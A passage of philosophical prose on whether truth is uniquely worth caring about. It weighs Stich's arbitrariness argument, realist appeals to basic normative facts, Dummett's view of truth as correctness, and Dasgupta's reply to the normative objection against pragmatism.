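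What a person wants, like what he believes, depends on which rule we use to pair his thoughts with the world. A thirsty man wants H2O under our rule, but under the rival rule he wants H2O or XYZ, so a glass of XYZ would satisfy him. If Stich is right that truth is not worth caring about because our rule is an accident, then getting what we want is not worth caring about either, because the same rule determines what we want. He then seems to have no right to judge ways of reasoning by whether they lead to things he values.

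James is better placed than Stich because he never claimed that truth was an arbitrary choice. He can still say that if the clerk wants to treat all the sick, the clerk ought to order 125 doses. This conditional "ought" does not require human interests to have any special standing in the universe. But his 1891 principle that creatures' demands ought to be satisfied for their own sake looks very much like a basic normative fact about demands rather than truth.

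### Accepting basic normative facts

Some philosophers are willing to accept such facts. In *Conceptions of Epistemic Value* (2021), Perrine argues that the value of things like true belief or knowledge is value full stop. He thinks the alternative, which he calls the Formal Conception, fails to explain why anyone should care that something has epistemic value. If true belief is valuable full stop, the villager with the dry house can't dismiss it as he might dismiss a good move in chess. Rickert held a view of this kind when he put the value of truth before any command to recognise it.

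A realist may reasonably say that error is bad without any further fact making it so. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and most people who think that a child's agony is bad do not expect a further fact to explain why. The realist can also say that "Why ought I to believe what I ought to believe?" is not a real question.

The realist will find it harder to show that she has picked the right basic fact. A defender of quuth could claim that people ought to believe "68 + 57 = 5", and that this is a basic fact which nothing explains. No observation of numbers, brains or marshes would prove him wrong. His claim is plainly absurd, but the realist can only say so. She is then relying on what seems evident to her, as Lotze did when he defended the laws of logic.

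The realist's basic fact also has no special connection with the correspondence theory. Peirce could have said that people simply ought to believe whatever would survive all further inquiry. If a correspondence theorist may add an unexplained ought to her theory, a pragmatist may add one to his. A critic who believes in basic normative facts therefore has grounds for judging beliefs, but those grounds don't come from her theory of truth.

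### Is correctness part of what "true" means?

Another answer to Dasgupta is that he has left something out of the concept of truth. Loewer cites the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that having the full concept of truth requires knowing that speakers try to say what is true. Dummett compared truth with winning a game. Someone could learn which positions count as checkmate and still not know what winning is, if nobody told him that players try to win. On this view, a person who asks whether truth or quuth is the standard of correctness has not understood the word "true".

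If "true" partly means "correct to believe", then truth is by definition the standard of correctness for belief. But the correspondence theorist still has to show that her causal relation, and not its rival, is truth. Similarly, if we define "the rightful king" as the man whom the people of a country ought to obey, it follows that they ought to obey the rightful king, but we still have to show that the man on the throne is the rightful king.

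A better reply is that nobody has to choose between relations. When the clerk wonders whether there were 125 fevers, he is thinking about fevers, not about how the plus sign connects with a function. To care whether his total is true is only to care whether there were 125 fevers. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition*, which defends truth as the central goal of thinking, argues that the rival properties do not really compete, because whichever we use stands for the same goal of believing and saying "p" only if p. Anyone who reinterpreted all the clerk's words would also reinterpret the words in which the clerk states this goal.

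Stich had considered a similar case in his reply to Harman, who distinguished a notion of truth that applies only to sentences in a person's own language of thought. Stich imagined a schoolboy who has never heard of valence, the number chemists use to describe how an element combines with others. The genie offers him many new scientific concepts and the beliefs of leading scientists. Stich argued that if the boy values truth only in this restricted sense, he should refuse, because that notion of truth does not apply to beliefs he cannot yet form.

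The boy can answer that he would like to know things he cannot yet ask about. To say so, he needs a general notion of truth that covers what the chemists believe, even though he cannot state those beliefs himself. He can get most of what he needs from ordinary speech. He can express the wish by saying "I want to believe what the chemists tell me only if they are right", without a theory of how the word "valence" connects with hydrogen.

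This reply explains why nobody worries about quuth in daily life. It also leaves little for the correspondence theory to explain, because the clerk can ask how many fevers there were, and correct himself when he has miscounted, without knowing which relation makes his words stand for fevers. And it does not work against somebody who does not care how many fevers there were.

### Is this an answer to the objection?

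The critic may feel that Dasgupta has agreed with her. She said that pragmatists have no grounds for judging beliefs, and he seems to reply that nobody has any unless there are basic normative facts. Even if other theories have the same problem, pragmatism still has it. Dasgupta's argument does not help pragmatists who want to prove that the bad-air belief is wrong regardless of anyone's practices.

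Critics of pragmatism have often used the normative objection as a reason to prefer the correspondence theory. The objection is that no description settles which beliefs are correct. Dasgupta accepts this and applies it to the correspondence theorist's description as well, so the objection gives less reason to prefer that theory.

How much he concedes also depends on what "by the lights of our practices" means. If it means whatever people say, the village could make 135 the right total by agreeing on it. But people who add also recount, look for mistakes and accept correction from anyone who finds one. So 135 is wrong by the lights of that practice, even if the whole village has written it down. The practice sets the clerk's aim, but whether he has achieved it depends on how many fevers there were.

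But if nobody in the village has ever added numbers as large as 57, every sum they have done fits quaddition as well as addition, just as the toll keeper's record fitted two patterns. If Brandom was right about such records, Dasgupta cannot just describe what people do either. He needs practices in which some answers are already correct, and a critic can ask what makes them correct.

In his reply to Stich, William Lycan suggested that we might defend our notion of truth as we would driving on the right. People could choose either side as long as they all chose the same one, but changing over would be expensive. Stich answered that a road has only two sides, whereas there are a great many properties like truth, so people could improve on theirs through a series of small changes. That may be possible in principle, but the villagers would have to find out whether each change was an improvement.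 If a change affected how the clerk counts fevers, they would need to know how many people had really been ill.
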